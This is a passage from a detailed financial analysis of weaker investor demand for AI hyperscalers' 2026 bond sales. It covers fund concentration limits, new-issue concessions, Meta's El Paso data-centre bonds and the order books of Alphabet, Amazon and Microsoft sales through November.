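| Weight of each company in the index | 0.54% | 0.96% |
| Fund's holding of each company | $54 million | $96 million |
| Room left under the limit | $96 million | $54 million |

The amount of each company's bonds that the fund can still buy falls by 44%, even though the manager's opinion of the company hasn't changed. If the manager also saves half of what remains for the company's next bond sale, the fund can buy at most $27 million today, less than a third of what it could have bought a year earlier.

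Index weights also create some demand. The fund in the example has to add $210 million of hyperscaler bonds over the year to keep up with the index, and a manager who doesn't buy them is betting against the sector. But unless new money comes in, the fund must sell something else to pay for them. Often it sells older hyperscaler bonds, as John Lloyd of Janus Henderson saw investors doing in July.

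Funds have less room for these bonds when they measure risk instead of market value. According to UBS's note of 27 July, as 董 reported it, the five investment-grade hyperscalers made up about 4.5% of the index by value but 6% by sensitivity to changes in yield, because so many of their bonds are long-dated. In 2024 the figures were 2.6% and 3.3%. UBS expected the share by sensitivity to reach 7% or 8% by the end of 2026 if its issuance forecasts proved right.

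Funds' limits on how much of one company's debt they can hold could well explain the lower orders for Amazon's July sale, since Amazon had already sold $67 billion of bonds that year. They don't explain the June sales well, because SpaceX had never sold bonds before and Nvidia had few outstanding, so hardly any funds can have been near their limits for either company. Yet each drew at least $40 billion less in orders than Oracle did in February.

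The explanation works for June only if managers were treating all these companies as one large bet on AI, and some evidence suggests they were. Lloyd said that some investors already held so many technology shares that they were less willing to add technology bonds. *Trickle-Down AI-conomics*, by DoubleLine's Mariya Entina, argues that AI spending also supports the earnings of utilities, manufacturers and infrastructure suppliers throughout the investment-grade index, so a slowdown would hurt many bonds that look unrelated.

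### Waiting for the next deal

Investors with room to buy more bonds may still decide to wait. Investors told *GlobalCapital* that more supply made it less urgent to chase each deal, and that buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds. John Queen of Capital Group said in *Chief Investment Officer* that even if the bonds looked like a good deal now, "they're going to be a better deal down the road."

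This reasoning assumes the borrower will keep selling bonds even as its costs rise. Queen thought a company expecting to earn 30% or more on AI might not care about paying an extra half or full percentage point of yield. Ryan Jungk of Newfleet Asset Management said the hyperscalers didn't necessarily mind flooding the market. Most companies try to keep bond investors happy so that their next sale goes well. If the hyperscalers care less about that, buyers gain more by waiting.

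Forecasts of future borrowing gave investors more reason to wait. Ma reported that analysts expected the five largest hyperscalers to sell $300 billion of bonds annually in the coming years. JPMorgan expected investment-grade bonds to provide about $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years. In late July UBS raised its forecast for hyperscaler debt in 2026 by $45 billion, to between $275 billion and $285 billion, after Alphabet and Microsoft increased their spending plans.

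Investors may have been put off by unexpectedly large sales as well as by the total volume of bonds. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* found that hyperscaler coverage ratios varied from one issue to the next but were modestly higher on the year, the opposite of Slok's trend. It singled out Amazon, which had "surprised the market with greater issuance and paid the price." BNY dates this weak sale to early June, but it must mean July, because it also links the sale to the slump in SpaceX's bonds, which did not exist until 23 June.

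BNY's analysis is undated and may include Alphabet's well-received August sale, which would help explain why it found a different trend. But its explanation still fits the uneven order totals better than a steady loss of appetite does. Investors who expected Amazon to sell no bonds until autumn had no reason to have cash ready in the first week of July, so soon after Nvidia's and SpaceX's sales.

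### Doubts about the 2040s and 2050s

Entina said that investors in 30-year bonds usually want a very stable business with a clear return on its spending, and that the long-run profitability of AI investment was still uncertain. DoubleLine therefore preferred to take shorter-term risks. Pramod Atluri of Capital Group said the technology was changing too quickly for anyone to predict what the industry would look like in ten years.

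This kind of doubt affects long bonds much more than short ones, because a five-year bond falls due while today's businesses are probably still earning well. Suppose investors decide that a hyperscaler will be as safe as before for ten years, but that its yearly chance of default will then be 0.5 percentage points higher than they had thought. If a default costs bondholders 60% of their money, the extra expected loss from year 11 is:

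0.5% × 60% = 0.3% a year

The five-year bond needs no extra yield, because it matures before the risk begins. At a yield of 6%, about 47% of the value of a 30-year bond's interest payments comes after year ten. That bond therefore needs roughly 0.3% × 0.47, or 14 basis points, of extra yield.

According to UBS's data, the average hyperscaler paid about 42 basis points more spread on 30-year bonds than on ten-year bonds, compared with 22 for all the investment-grade companies that sold several maturities that year. A fairly small doubt about repayment in the 2040s and 2050s could explain most of the difference. Lloyd also noted that the hyperscalers' short-term borrowing costs were stable, which suggests that investors were not worried about repayment in the next few years.

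In the same note, UBS named three causes of the weaker demand. The first was pressure on profits, as customers moved to cheaper AI models and the prices of memory and other hardware rose. The second was uncertainty about when the spending would produce revenue, which led investors to demand more yield for long-term risk. The third was rising interest rates, which had increased losses on long-term bonds.

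Some investors had doubts about AI before July, however. DoubleLine was cautious about the sector's growing debt in November 2025, according to Reuters' *DoubleLine wary of AI funding wave that could alter US high-grade debt market* (2025). By January 2026, investors managing trillions of dollars had begun to trim their holdings for fear of an AI bubble, City AM reported. Yet in February investors ordered more than nine times as much of Alphabet's 100-year bond as was on sale, so any serious doubts they had about the distant future of AI companies did not deter them.

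Investors' doubts may have deepened in the spring, when the companies raised their spending forecasts, but there is little evidence of this before July. In late June, Alphabet's long-dated dollar bonds from February still traded at tighter spreads than when they were issued.

Slok's own emphasis moved in this direction over the summer. The 15 July note on coverage ratios discussed only supply. Two weeks later, the first question listed in Apollo's *The Market Is Asking Questions* (2026) was whether AI spending would pay off, and how quickly. By mid-September Slok wrote that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals," noting that the cost of insuring against default had risen for hyperscalers but not for banks. This is reasonable evidence about the market in September, but weak evidence of why investors withdrew orders on 7 July.

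### Interest rates and falling shares

Average coverage for investment-grade bonds slipped only slightly, which suggests that general market weakness explains little of the fall in orders for Big Tech's bonds. In September, Queen described "a tale of two markets", with wide spreads on hyperscaler bonds and historically tight spreads on most others.

The US Treasury was also selling a lot of debt, as the federal deficit was on course for $2 trillion that fiscal year. Corporate and government bonds compete for some of the same money, especially at long maturities. But the average bid-to-cover ratio at auctions of 20-year and 30-year Treasuries had fallen only modestly in 2026, and BNY considered it within its historical range. If investors had generally lost interest in long bonds, those auctions would probably have gone worse.

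In an ordinary downturn, spreads on corporate bonds widen while Treasury yields fall, so a long corporate bond loses value from the wider spread but gains value from the lower yield. Campe Goodman, another Wellington portfolio manager, said that the Middle East conflict and the AI boom were both supply shocks, and that spreads and Treasury yields are more likely to rise together after such shocks. Long bonds then offer less protection, and Wellington had moderately reduced its holdings of them. This could explain weaker demand for 30-year hyperscaler bonds even if investors had no doubts about AI, but it should have reduced demand for other companies' long bonds as well.

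Much of the pressure on interest rates also came too late to affect orders for Amazon's bonds. UBS wrote that the 30-year Treasury yield had risen by about 30 basis points in the month to 27 July, but about two-thirds of that month came after Amazon's sale. Mortgage News Daily's *Just Another Reasonably Bad Day For Bonds* describes bets made on 22 July that official rates would rise, with the ten-year yield at about 4.65%.

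Kimi K3, the latest trigger of the sell-off in technology shares that Ma described, came out too late to have caused the fall in orders. The model, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was much cheaper than the leading American ones. Fortune covered its release on 16 July, nine days after Amazon sold its bonds and a day after Slok published the chart. The release may still have affected how investors read the chart.

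Shares had been weakening before that. Montgomery Investment Management's *Watching hyperscaler debt* says the large technology companies in the Magnificent Seven had lagged behind the rest of the market since 1 May. The outlet that published 后's article reported on 3 July that four US memory-chip companies had lost $340 billion of market value in two days. BNY also mentions the unwinding of positions at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI companies. These events happened early enough to make investors nervous on 7 July, but nobody has shown how much they reduced orders.

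### A rational price for more debt

JPMorgan's strategists took a calmer view, writing on 14 July that hyperscaler spreads were widening because investors were "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance," as Ma reported. On this view, investors still wanted the bonds, but issuers had to offer higher yields to sell more of them. JPMorgan had helped manage Amazon's bond sale the week before, so it had a reason to sound reassuring.

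The finances of every company except Oracle support the bank's view. *AI Bonds Could Devour The Credit Markets*, in Barron's, compares each company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. The ratio was 0.22 at Microsoft, 0.49 at Alphabet, 0.56 at Amazon and 0.57 at Meta, but 4.1 at Oracle. By late July S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk. Axios reported that Moody's analysts found credit metrics "still very strong for most of these companies," but also saw a material shift in how the companies financed themselves.

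Even in July, investors' final orders for Amazon's bonds exceeded the amount on sale by $16 billion. UBS gave three causes for the weakness but called it a speed bump. According to 董, Neil Sun of RBC Global Asset Management still said in late October that the problem was digesting supply and that the companies were doing well.

Low debt is less comforting to investors worried about the supply of new bonds, because it means the companies can borrow much more. One analyst cited by Barron's calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could add $852 billion of debt by 2030 and still owe only one year's earnings. Even when repayment is almost certain, bondholders can lose money if each new sale pushes down the price of the bonds they already hold.

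### Can the evidence separate supply from doubt?

Heavy supply and doubt about AI would both weaken demand for long bonds in particular, because hyperscalers have borrowed most heavily there. They accounted for 13% of the ten-year bonds sold in 2026 up to 27 May but more than 30% of the 30-year bonds, according to PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*. Weak orders for a 30-year bond could therefore mean that buyers doubted the companies' prospects into the 2050s, or that they had already bought enough 30-year bonds.

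Two earlier episodes, both unrelated to AI, show that supply alone can have a large effect. The gap between ten-year and 30-year spreads for investment-grade borrowers was 80 to 85 basis points during the takeover boom of 2013 to 2015, and 60 to 65 in late 2016, when new rules led banks to issue more debt. Both were well above UBS's figure of 42.

Past bond supply does not explain why insuring against default cost more for Meta than for Amazon. By late July, according to UBS, insurance on Alphabet and Amazon cost 10 to 15 basis points a year more than on Microsoft, and insurance on Meta cost about 20 basis points more than on Alphabet and Amazon. Yet Amazon had sold $92 billion of bonds in 2026 and Meta only $25 billion. UBS's explanation is that Meta had less to show for its AI spending. But UBS also expected Meta to borrow faster in the second half of the year, and investors may have been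 pricing in that future supply.

When Oracle announced in February that it would sell shares and probably issue bonds only once more that year, the spread on its existing bonds narrowed by about 30 basis points. In June Alphabet announced that it would raise more than $80 billion from shares, but it set no similar limit on its borrowing. This reportedly did little to help its bonds, because investors took it as a sign of more AI spending and more debt to come. The contrast suggests that Oracle's bondholders cared a good deal about the limit on supply. But they also had more to gain from the new shares, because Oracle's debt relative to earnings was about eight times Alphabet's.

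## What did weaker order books cost the borrowers?

A company pays for weak demand through a higher interest rate, which it fixes on the day of the sale and owes until the bond matures. When orders are plentiful, the banks can cut the opening spread a long way before too many investors leave. In February, Oracle's $129 billion of orders let it price its bonds 5 to 15 basis points below fair value, according to GlobalCapital, although Informa Connect estimated only about 1 basis point. In July, Amazon paid 18 to 21 basis points more on its longest bonds than its existing debt yielded.

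A smaller cut in the spread and a larger concession both measure the same final yield, the first against the opening spread and the second against the company's older bonds, so they are not separate costs. The concession is usually the better guide, because banks that expect weak demand can open at a higher spread and leave themselves more room to cut it. Amazon's banks cut the spread almost as much in July as in March, although orders were far weaker in July.

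A fall in the value of a company's older bonds also raises the cost of its next sale. The interest payments on the older bonds are fixed, so the company owes nothing extra on them, but investors use their yields to price new ones. Suppose the older bonds trade at a spread of 100 basis points and the company sells new ones at 120. If the older bonds then settle at 115, a later sale with a concession of only 10 would still have a spread of 125. Sage Advisory, an investment firm quoted by Murugaboopathy, saw a similar pattern in 2026, with each very large deal pushing spreads wider and only a modest recovery afterward.

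### Fifty million dollars a year

If Amazon had paid an extra 20 basis points on the whole July sale, the yearly cost would be:

$25 billion × 0.20% = $50 million

The figure of $50 million a year is probably too high, because Bank of America's estimate of the concession covered only the longest bonds. Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the year to March, or about $50 million every three hours. But its free cash flow was only $1.2 billion, and $50 million is about 4% of that. Amazon would also pay the concession every year, so if the average bond in the sale lasted 20 years, the total cost would be $1 billion.

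The median concession across the sector rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, according to Murugaboopathy's analysis of LSEG data. That increase would cost Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle roughly $190 million a year on the $194 billion of bonds they had sold by 7 July. This is a crude estimate, because the median counts small and large sales equally and concessions varied widely even in 2025, when Meta paid far more than the median.

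### The premium on hyperscaler bonds

Concessions measure only the discount on the day of a sale. Bank of America also compared the bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with other companies' bonds of similar rating and maturity. By mid-July the five companies' bonds yielded about 0.6 percentage points more, the largest premium of any investment-grade sector. On $25 billion of new bonds, that premium adds $150 million a year in interest. Goldman Sachs expected the five to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, on which the same premium would cost $2.4 billion a year.

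Other comparisons gave much smaller premiums. In August, Karen Choi of Capital Group put the average spread on technology bonds at 89 basis points, only 9 more than the average for the investment-grade market, according to CTV News. But most hyperscalers have better credit ratings than the average company in that market, so they would normally pay a smaller spread. Neil Sutherland of the fund manager Schroders said that technology bonds had smaller spreads than the market until recently.

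The portfolio manager Michael Lebowitz rejected talk of "carnage" in *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), arguing that the trouble was confined to Oracle. The other four companies' spreads had been fairly flat, and since the start of 2025 they had been no higher than the average for AA-rated bonds.

Oracle alone probably can't explain Bank of America's figure of a 0.6-point average premium. According to CreditSights figures in GlobalCapital, Oracle owed about a quarter of the combined debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. To produce that average by itself, its debt would have had to yield about 2.3 points more than similar BBB bonds, but its bond due in 2031 yielded only 1.8 points more than Treasuries. That bond is also Lebowitz's main example. If the rest of the comparison uses similar maturities, it leaves out the long bonds that worried investors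 most.

UBS found that spreads on several recent technology bonds, especially those of more than 20 years, had widened by 20 to 50 basis points after the bonds were sold, 董 reported. On a 30-year bond yielding 6%, that cuts the price by roughly 3% to 7%. UBS expected spreads on long hyperscaler bonds to widen by another 10 to 15 basis points over about six months. It also thought companies that sold bonds early would find buyers more easily than those that waited. Borrowers who believe this have a reason to sell sooner, which would bring supply forward and make the problem worse.

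By late July, the extra spread on a 30-year bond over a ten-year one was about 20 basis points larger for hyperscalers than for other companies. PIMCO attributed this gap to heavy issuance of 30-year bonds and said it was already growing in May, well before Amazon's weak sale. So the thin order book in July did not cause all of the increase in long-term borrowing costs. The heavy supply was probably both reducing orders and raising yields.

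More than half of the increase in hyperscalers' 30-year borrowing costs came from higher Treasury yields, which affect every company that borrows in dollars. Later in the summer, 30-year Treasury yields were about 40 basis points higher than at the start of the year, while hyperscaler spreads had widened by around 30, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*. A hyperscaler selling a 30-year bond therefore paid about 0.7 percentage points more than in January.

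### Meta's data centre in El Paso

In late July, investors bought $12.55 billion of bonds to finance a Meta data centre in El Paso, Texas. Meta had arranged a very similar deal in October 2025 for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, so comparing the two helps measure the change in borrowing costs. 赵's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升* reports that an S&P analyst called the new deal almost a copy of the old one.

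Sopaipilla Investor, not Meta, sold the El Paso bonds. BlackRock holds its 80% share of the project through this company. Meta manages construction and will rent the whole campus. Meta (2026) put the development cost at about $14 billion. BlackRock's share of that is about $11.2 billion, less than the bonds raised. Part of the difference may cover interest until 2028, when Meta starts paying rent.

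Meta's rent will repay the bonds, which mature in 2048. Its leases initially run for four years, and it can extend them four times, up to a total of 20 years. Meta has guaranteed part of the campus's value to protect the lenders if it leaves early. The guarantee starts at about $13 billion, shrinks over time and applies for the first 16 years of the leases. If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $12 billion and the campus was worth $8 billion, it could owe up to $4 billion.

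The bondholders have no direct claim on the buildings, Zhao noted, and Meta could cancel the leases without penalty if a severe accident delayed the project by more than 18 months. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating, while Fitch and KBRA gave them AA-, the same as Meta's.

Despite those ratings, the bonds yielded 7.534%, a level more common for junk bonds, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). Orders reached $20 billion, 1.6 times the amount sold, the same as the final ratio in Amazon's July sale. The banks first offered a yield 2.875 percentage points above Treasuries and ended at the same spread, which 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) called rare for an investment-grade bond.

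By Bloomberg's figures, the Louisiana bonds were trading at a spread about 0.4 points lower that day. 李 put the gap at about 0.5 points in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*. 赵 reported that while the banks were still marketing the El Paso bonds, some investors wanted 0.4 points more than buyers had received in the October deal itself. On $12.55 billion, 0.4 points is again about $50 million a year, though that cost will fall as Sopaipilla repays the principal. Meta will in effect pay it through the rent.

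Some of that extra cost may have been unnecessary. The bonds rose in early trading on the Monday, and their spread narrowed to around 2.6 points. If Sopaipilla had sold them at that spread, it would have saved about $35 million a year.

Keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet cost much more than the thin order book did. In April, Meta had sold 40-year bonds in its own name at a spread of 147 basis points, about half the 287.5 on the El Paso bonds. The difference comes to about $175 million a year on the El Paso deal. Part of that gap probably reflects the worse market in July, but Meta was evidently willing to pay a lot for the arrangement.

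In return, Meta can count its use of the campus as rent instead of capital spending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture*). This appeals to a company whose shareholders already worry about its spending. But bond investors can include the leases and guarantees when they judge how much Meta owes. Axios reported that Nikkei put such off-balance-sheet obligations at $1.65 trillion across the major hyperscalers.

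### New currencies and new shares

Hyperscalers also looked for buyers outside the dollar market. By October they had raised $48 billion in European currencies in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total, according to Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*. Alphabet sold its first Australian-dollar bonds, worth A$5.5 billion.

A company that borrows at lower interest rates in euros or Swiss francs and swaps the money into dollars loses most of the saving to the cost of the swap. Sven Wagner of the asset manager Swisscanto told Morningstar that spreads on Amazon's Swiss franc bonds were similar to those on its euro bonds and clearly higher than those on its dollar bonds. The main attraction of borrowing in these currencies was therefore probably the new buyers, especially insurers and pension funds that did not already hold much of the companies' debt.

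Selling shares instead of bonds avoids interest. In June, Alphabet increased a planned share programme from $80 billion to $84.75 billion because demand was strong, according to Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* (2026). In July, Alphabet could still raise about half of that by gradually selling new shares at the market price, according to Aviva Investors (2026). Oracle had sold $5 billion of preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares and planned to sell another $20 billion of shares.

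These sales dilute Oracle's existing shareholders much more than Alphabet's. Alphabet was worth $4.24 trillion in late July, so its $84.75 billion of new shares is about 2% of the company. Oracle was worth $361 billion, so its $25 billion is about 7%. A concession of 20 basis points on $84.75 billion of bonds would have cost Alphabet around $170 million a year, which is too little by itself to justify giving new shareholders 2% of all future profits. Alphabet more likely wanted to save some borrowing capacity for later.

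Both changes began before Amazon's July sale. Alphabet borrowed in sterling and Swiss francs in February, when orders for its dollar bonds were very strong, and announced the share programme in June. The companies seem to have expected that they would eventually find it hard to raise all the money they needed in the dollar bond market.

They could also sell bonds less often. Dan Mead, who runs investment-grade bond underwriting at Bank of America, told Zhitong Finance that raising money only once or twice a year lowers costs and reduces the risk of selling in a bad market. But each sale then has to be bigger, which tends to lower its coverage. A company that does this might report a lower coverage ratio than before and still save money over the year.

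### Speed before price

Campe Goodman of Wellington said competition in AI was so fierce that the companies seemed ready to sell tens of billions of dollars of bonds whatever the market conditions or interest rate. TwentyFour Asset Management agreed that "they are not price sensitive issuers". It calculated that hyperscalers had earned an average return of 17.75% on invested capital over 20 years, compared with borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7%.

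That comparison is a little too favourable, because most of those returns came from software, advertising and online services, and new AI data centres may earn much less. But if the companies are right about AI, a delay would cost them far more than a higher spread. Suppose the El Paso campus earns 10% a year on its $14 billion cost. Opening it a month late would cost about $117 million, which is more than two years of the extra interest on its bonds compared with the Louisiana bonds.

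The companies could also have reduced their interest bills by selling shorter bonds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* reports that in August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested AI companies issue more medium-term debt and less long-term debt. By TwentyFour's count, 41% of the bonds the companies sold in 2025 and 2026 had maturities above 15 years, compared with 16% for the US corporate index. Long bonds cost more, but a company that sells them doesn't have to refinance while it is still finding out whether its data centres are profitable.

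John Lloyd of Janus Henderson considered the hyperscalers' short-term borrowing costs stable in July. But they rose over a longer period, as Murugaboopathy's figures for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle show. The table gives median spreads in basis points.

| Maturity of new bonds | 2025 | 2026, to 7 July | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 | 10 |
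| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 | 9.5 |

Spreads on new short bonds rose by a third, the same increase in basis points as on long ones. The medians depend on which companies sold bonds, so they don't disprove Lloyd's account of the market in July. A spread of 40 basis points is still low. On $1 billion of bonds, an increase of 10 basis points costs the borrower $1 million a year.

Weaker borrowers were less able to ignore borrowing costs. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to raise money in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

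Goldman Sachs expected market saturation and the concentration of debt in a few borrowers to constrain the largest companies more tightly as issuance accelerated. Choi said many pension and insurance investors limit any one company's debt to about 2% or 3% of their assets, and a fund that has reached its limit can't buy more of that company's debt, whatever the yield.

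## Did demand recover after July?

Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds on 6 August, a month after Amazon's weak sale. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, or 4.6 times the amount sold, compared with a peak of $62 billion for that Amazon sale. Only Oracle in February and Amazon in March had drawn more orders that year, according to The Next Web.

### Alphabet's terms

The timing looked poor because in July Alphabet had raised its 2026 spending plan to as much as $205 billion and reported its first negative free cash flow since its stock-market debut in 2004. The new plan had helped trigger a sell-off in technology bonds.

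Alphabet's banks initially offered yields up to 40 basis points above those on the company's existing bonds, Outlook Business (2026) reported, and marketed the 40-year bond at about 155 basis points over Treasuries. They later cut that spread to 130. Reports of the sale don't give the final premium over existing bonds, but if the 40-year bond started with the full 40 basis points, it ended with about 15.

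In February Alphabet had paid a spread of 95 basis points on a 40-year bond. On the same estimate, 20 of the extra 35 basis points came from the fall in the price of its older bonds, and the other 15 were the new concession.

Alphabet attracted orders even though its sale included long-dated bonds. The tranche sizes in The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026) show that $10 billion of the $25 billion matures in 2046 or later, as much long debt as Oracle sold in February.

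Alphabet also told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026) describes the message as probably meant to calm fears of too many technology bonds coming to market. Alphabet had already sold dollar bonds in February, so investors could infer that the next sale would come in 2027. A fund that wanted more Alphabet bonds before then had a reason to place its whole order in August, much as Oracle's buyers had in February.

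Alphabet appears to have kept to the plan. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reports that it issued $45 billion of dollar notes in the first nine months of the year, equal to its February and August sales combined. But the plan covered only the US market. Between mid-August and late November, Alphabet also sold bonds in five other currencies, worth roughly $17 billion if its Hong Kong and Singapore sales were at their minimum sizes. Those bonds added to Alphabet's debt but not to the supply of bonds in the dollar market.

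### A test of the July ratio

Alphabet attracted $115 billion of orders a month later, so investors were still willing to buy hyperscaler debt at some yields. July's ratio probably reflected how much they wanted at the yield Amazon offered, so soon after Nvidia's and SpaceX's sales. Alphabet's 40-year bond pays 6.5%, compared with Amazon's highest rate of 6.25%, and Alphabet has a slightly better credit rating.

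Yield explains less than this comparison suggests. Amazon's banks had also opened at about 40 basis points above the yield on the company's older bonds, and they finished with a concession of 18 to 21 basis points, probably more than Alphabet's. Alphabet's offer was therefore no more generous than Amazon's relative to each company's own debt. Alphabet's yield was higher because prices had fallen across the whole market for such bonds, including Treasuries.

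The borrower may matter more. Alphabet's dollar sales drew peak orders of about $90 billion in November 2025, $103 billion in February and $115 billion in August. Its coverage ratio fell from 5.2 in February to 4.6 in August only because it sold more bonds. Demand for Alphabet's debt may never have fallen, in which case the August orders don't show a recovery. Another ordinary dollar bond from Amazon would be a much better test, but Amazon had not sold one by early December.

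The market was also calmer. The Next Web took Alphabet's order book as a sign that investors were again keen to lend to the strongest companies, but the El Paso data-centre bonds had already rallied in late July, so some of the improvement came before Alphabet's bond sale.

Alphabet's $115 billion is a peak order total, so it isn't directly comparable with Amazon's lowest ratio, 1.6 times, which is based on final orders. The peak ratios, 4.6 for Alphabet and 2.5 for Amazon, are directly comparable. Alphabet's final order total isn't public, but the cut of 25 basis points allows an estimate.

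| Assumed loss of orders | Final orders, $ billion | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% per basis point, the average in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample | 92 | 3.7 |
| 1.7% per basis point, as at Amazon in July | 66 | 2.6 |

Investors would have had to withdraw $75 billion of orders, or 65% of the peak, for Alphabet's final ratio to match Amazon's 1.6. Even Amazon's sale in November 2025 lost only about half of its peak orders. The gap between the two companies' ratios is therefore almost certainly real, though its exact size is unknown.

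### Australian dollars and sterling

On 19 August Alphabet raised A$5.5 billion in its first Australian-dollar bond sale. Orders exceeded A$18 billion, or 3.3 times the amount sold, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Raises $3.9B in First Australian Bond Sale as AI Spending Surges* (2026). In July Alphabet's finance chief had said the company's debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in twelve months. Australian funds held little of that debt in their own currency, so they had more room to buy it than American funds did.

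Amazon sold its first sterling bonds on 9 September, raising £4.25 billion in four tranches. Orders peaked at about £12 billion and ended at £10.65 billion, or 2.5 times the amount sold, according to Bahceli's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Alphabet's sterling sale in February had drawn orders for about five times the amount sold. "It does show that demand is not unlimited," said Gordon Shannon of TwentyFour Asset Management, who blamed the difference on worries about sustained borrowing by hyperscalers.

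That comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, because heavy demand for the 100-year bond raised Alphabet's figure. The rest of Alphabet's sale was covered about 4.5 times. Amazon's coverage in sterling was also higher than in its earlier euro and Canadian dollar sales, which were each covered about 2 times. Orders for the sterling bonds fell by only 11% when the banks cut the yield, compared with 34% in July. But the sterling sale raised less than $6 billion, so it is weak evidence of whether Amazon could again find buyers for $25 billion of bonds in one day.

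### Microsoft's first dollar bonds in nine years

No large hyperscaler sold investment-grade dollar bonds for the next seven weeks. Then, on 29 October, Microsoft sold $25 billion in ten tranches, its first such sale since 2017. Orders reached $115 billion (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*), again 4.6 times the amount sold. Söderlund does not specify whether this was the peak or the final total.

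Microsoft sold its bonds on the day Alphabet's shares lost about $500 billion in value, their largest one-day fall ever, after weak growth in Alphabet's search business and heavy spending (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*). Microsoft's sale shows that a strong borrower could attract enough orders even in a bad market.

Microsoft had two advantages over its rivals. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only companies with the top AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P. Microsoft also expected to keep generating free cash flow through June 2027, while the other hyperscalers had begun to burn cash, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026).

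The banks first offered Microsoft's 40-year bonds at up to 135 basis points over Treasuries. Similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings, had about the same spread, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Investors could therefore order the safest bond in the group without giving up yield, and the banks were able to cut the spread to 105 basis points.

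Microsoft still paid a premium. Its new 30-year bond was priced at 95 basis points over Treasuries, while its older bond due in 2057 traded at 74, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). The 21-point gap is an imperfect measure of the concession, because the older bond pays only 4.5% and trades well below face value. Even so, the gap is about as large as Amazon's concession in July, although Microsoft's peak orders were nearly twice Amazon's. The new bonds weakened by 2 or 3 basis points the next morning, a small move after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel.

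Scarcity also helped demand. By Atkins' count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold $182 billion of bonds in the US market by 30 October. They had sold $132 billion by 7 July, and Alphabet and Microsoft sold the other $50 billion. Dollar investors had therefore gone 12 weeks without a new bond from any of the five. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K, expected strong demand for such rare long-dated AAA bonds at yields above 6%, and thought the demand also showed investors' appetite for a different issuer.

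Jack Janasiewicz of Natixis told Bloomberg that credit markets were sorting winners from losers, and that they remained open, though not to everyone.

### November's sales

In November, four days after its record share-price fall, Alphabet raised €6 billion in seven tranches. 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元* (2026) reported that orders exceeded €17.1 billion, nearly 2.9 times the amount sold, and were strongest for the longest bonds. The ratio was higher than the 2.0 times in Alphabet's May euro sale only because Alphabet sold a third fewer bonds. Investors ordered slightly less than in May, and spreads were wider on every tranche. If the €17.1 billion was the peak order total, it should be compared with May's peak of €25.2 billion, and orders would have fallen by about a third.

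Oracle returned to the dollar market on the same day with $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of new shares. It sold the shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous close, according to EconoTimes. The reports of the sale give no order total for the notes, so any calculation of autumn coverage leaves out Oracle, the weakest credit among the five hyperscalers. The notes carried high interest rates, and the sale shows only that Oracle could find buyers at those rates.

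Alphabet's first Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds, on 12 November, show how much early order figures can depend on the banks themselves. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) breaks down the early orders, in billions of local dollars.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sale under consideration | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Early orders | over 24 | over 2.5 |
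| Of which from the banks managing the sale | 12.78 | 0.79 |
| Ratio with the banks' orders | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Ratio without them | 1.4 | 1.1 |

More than half the Hong Kong orders came from the managing banks. Some of these orders may have been genuine, because banks buy highly rated bonds for their own reserves. But in Singapore, orders from investors other than the managing banks barely covered the minimum sale at that point, although more may have arrived later in the day.

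Alphabet then raised C$6 billion on 20 November, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). The table lists the ordinary bond sales since July that have public order totals, but omits the Asian figures because they are incomplete. Amounts are in billions of the currency sold.

| Sale in 2026 | Amount sold | Orders | Ratio | Order book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
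| Alphabet, US dollars, 6 August | 25 | 115 | 4.6 | peak |
| Alphabet, Australian dollars, 19 August | 5.5 | over 18 | 3.3 | not stated |
| Amazon, sterling, 9 September | 4.25 | 10.65 | 2.5 | final |
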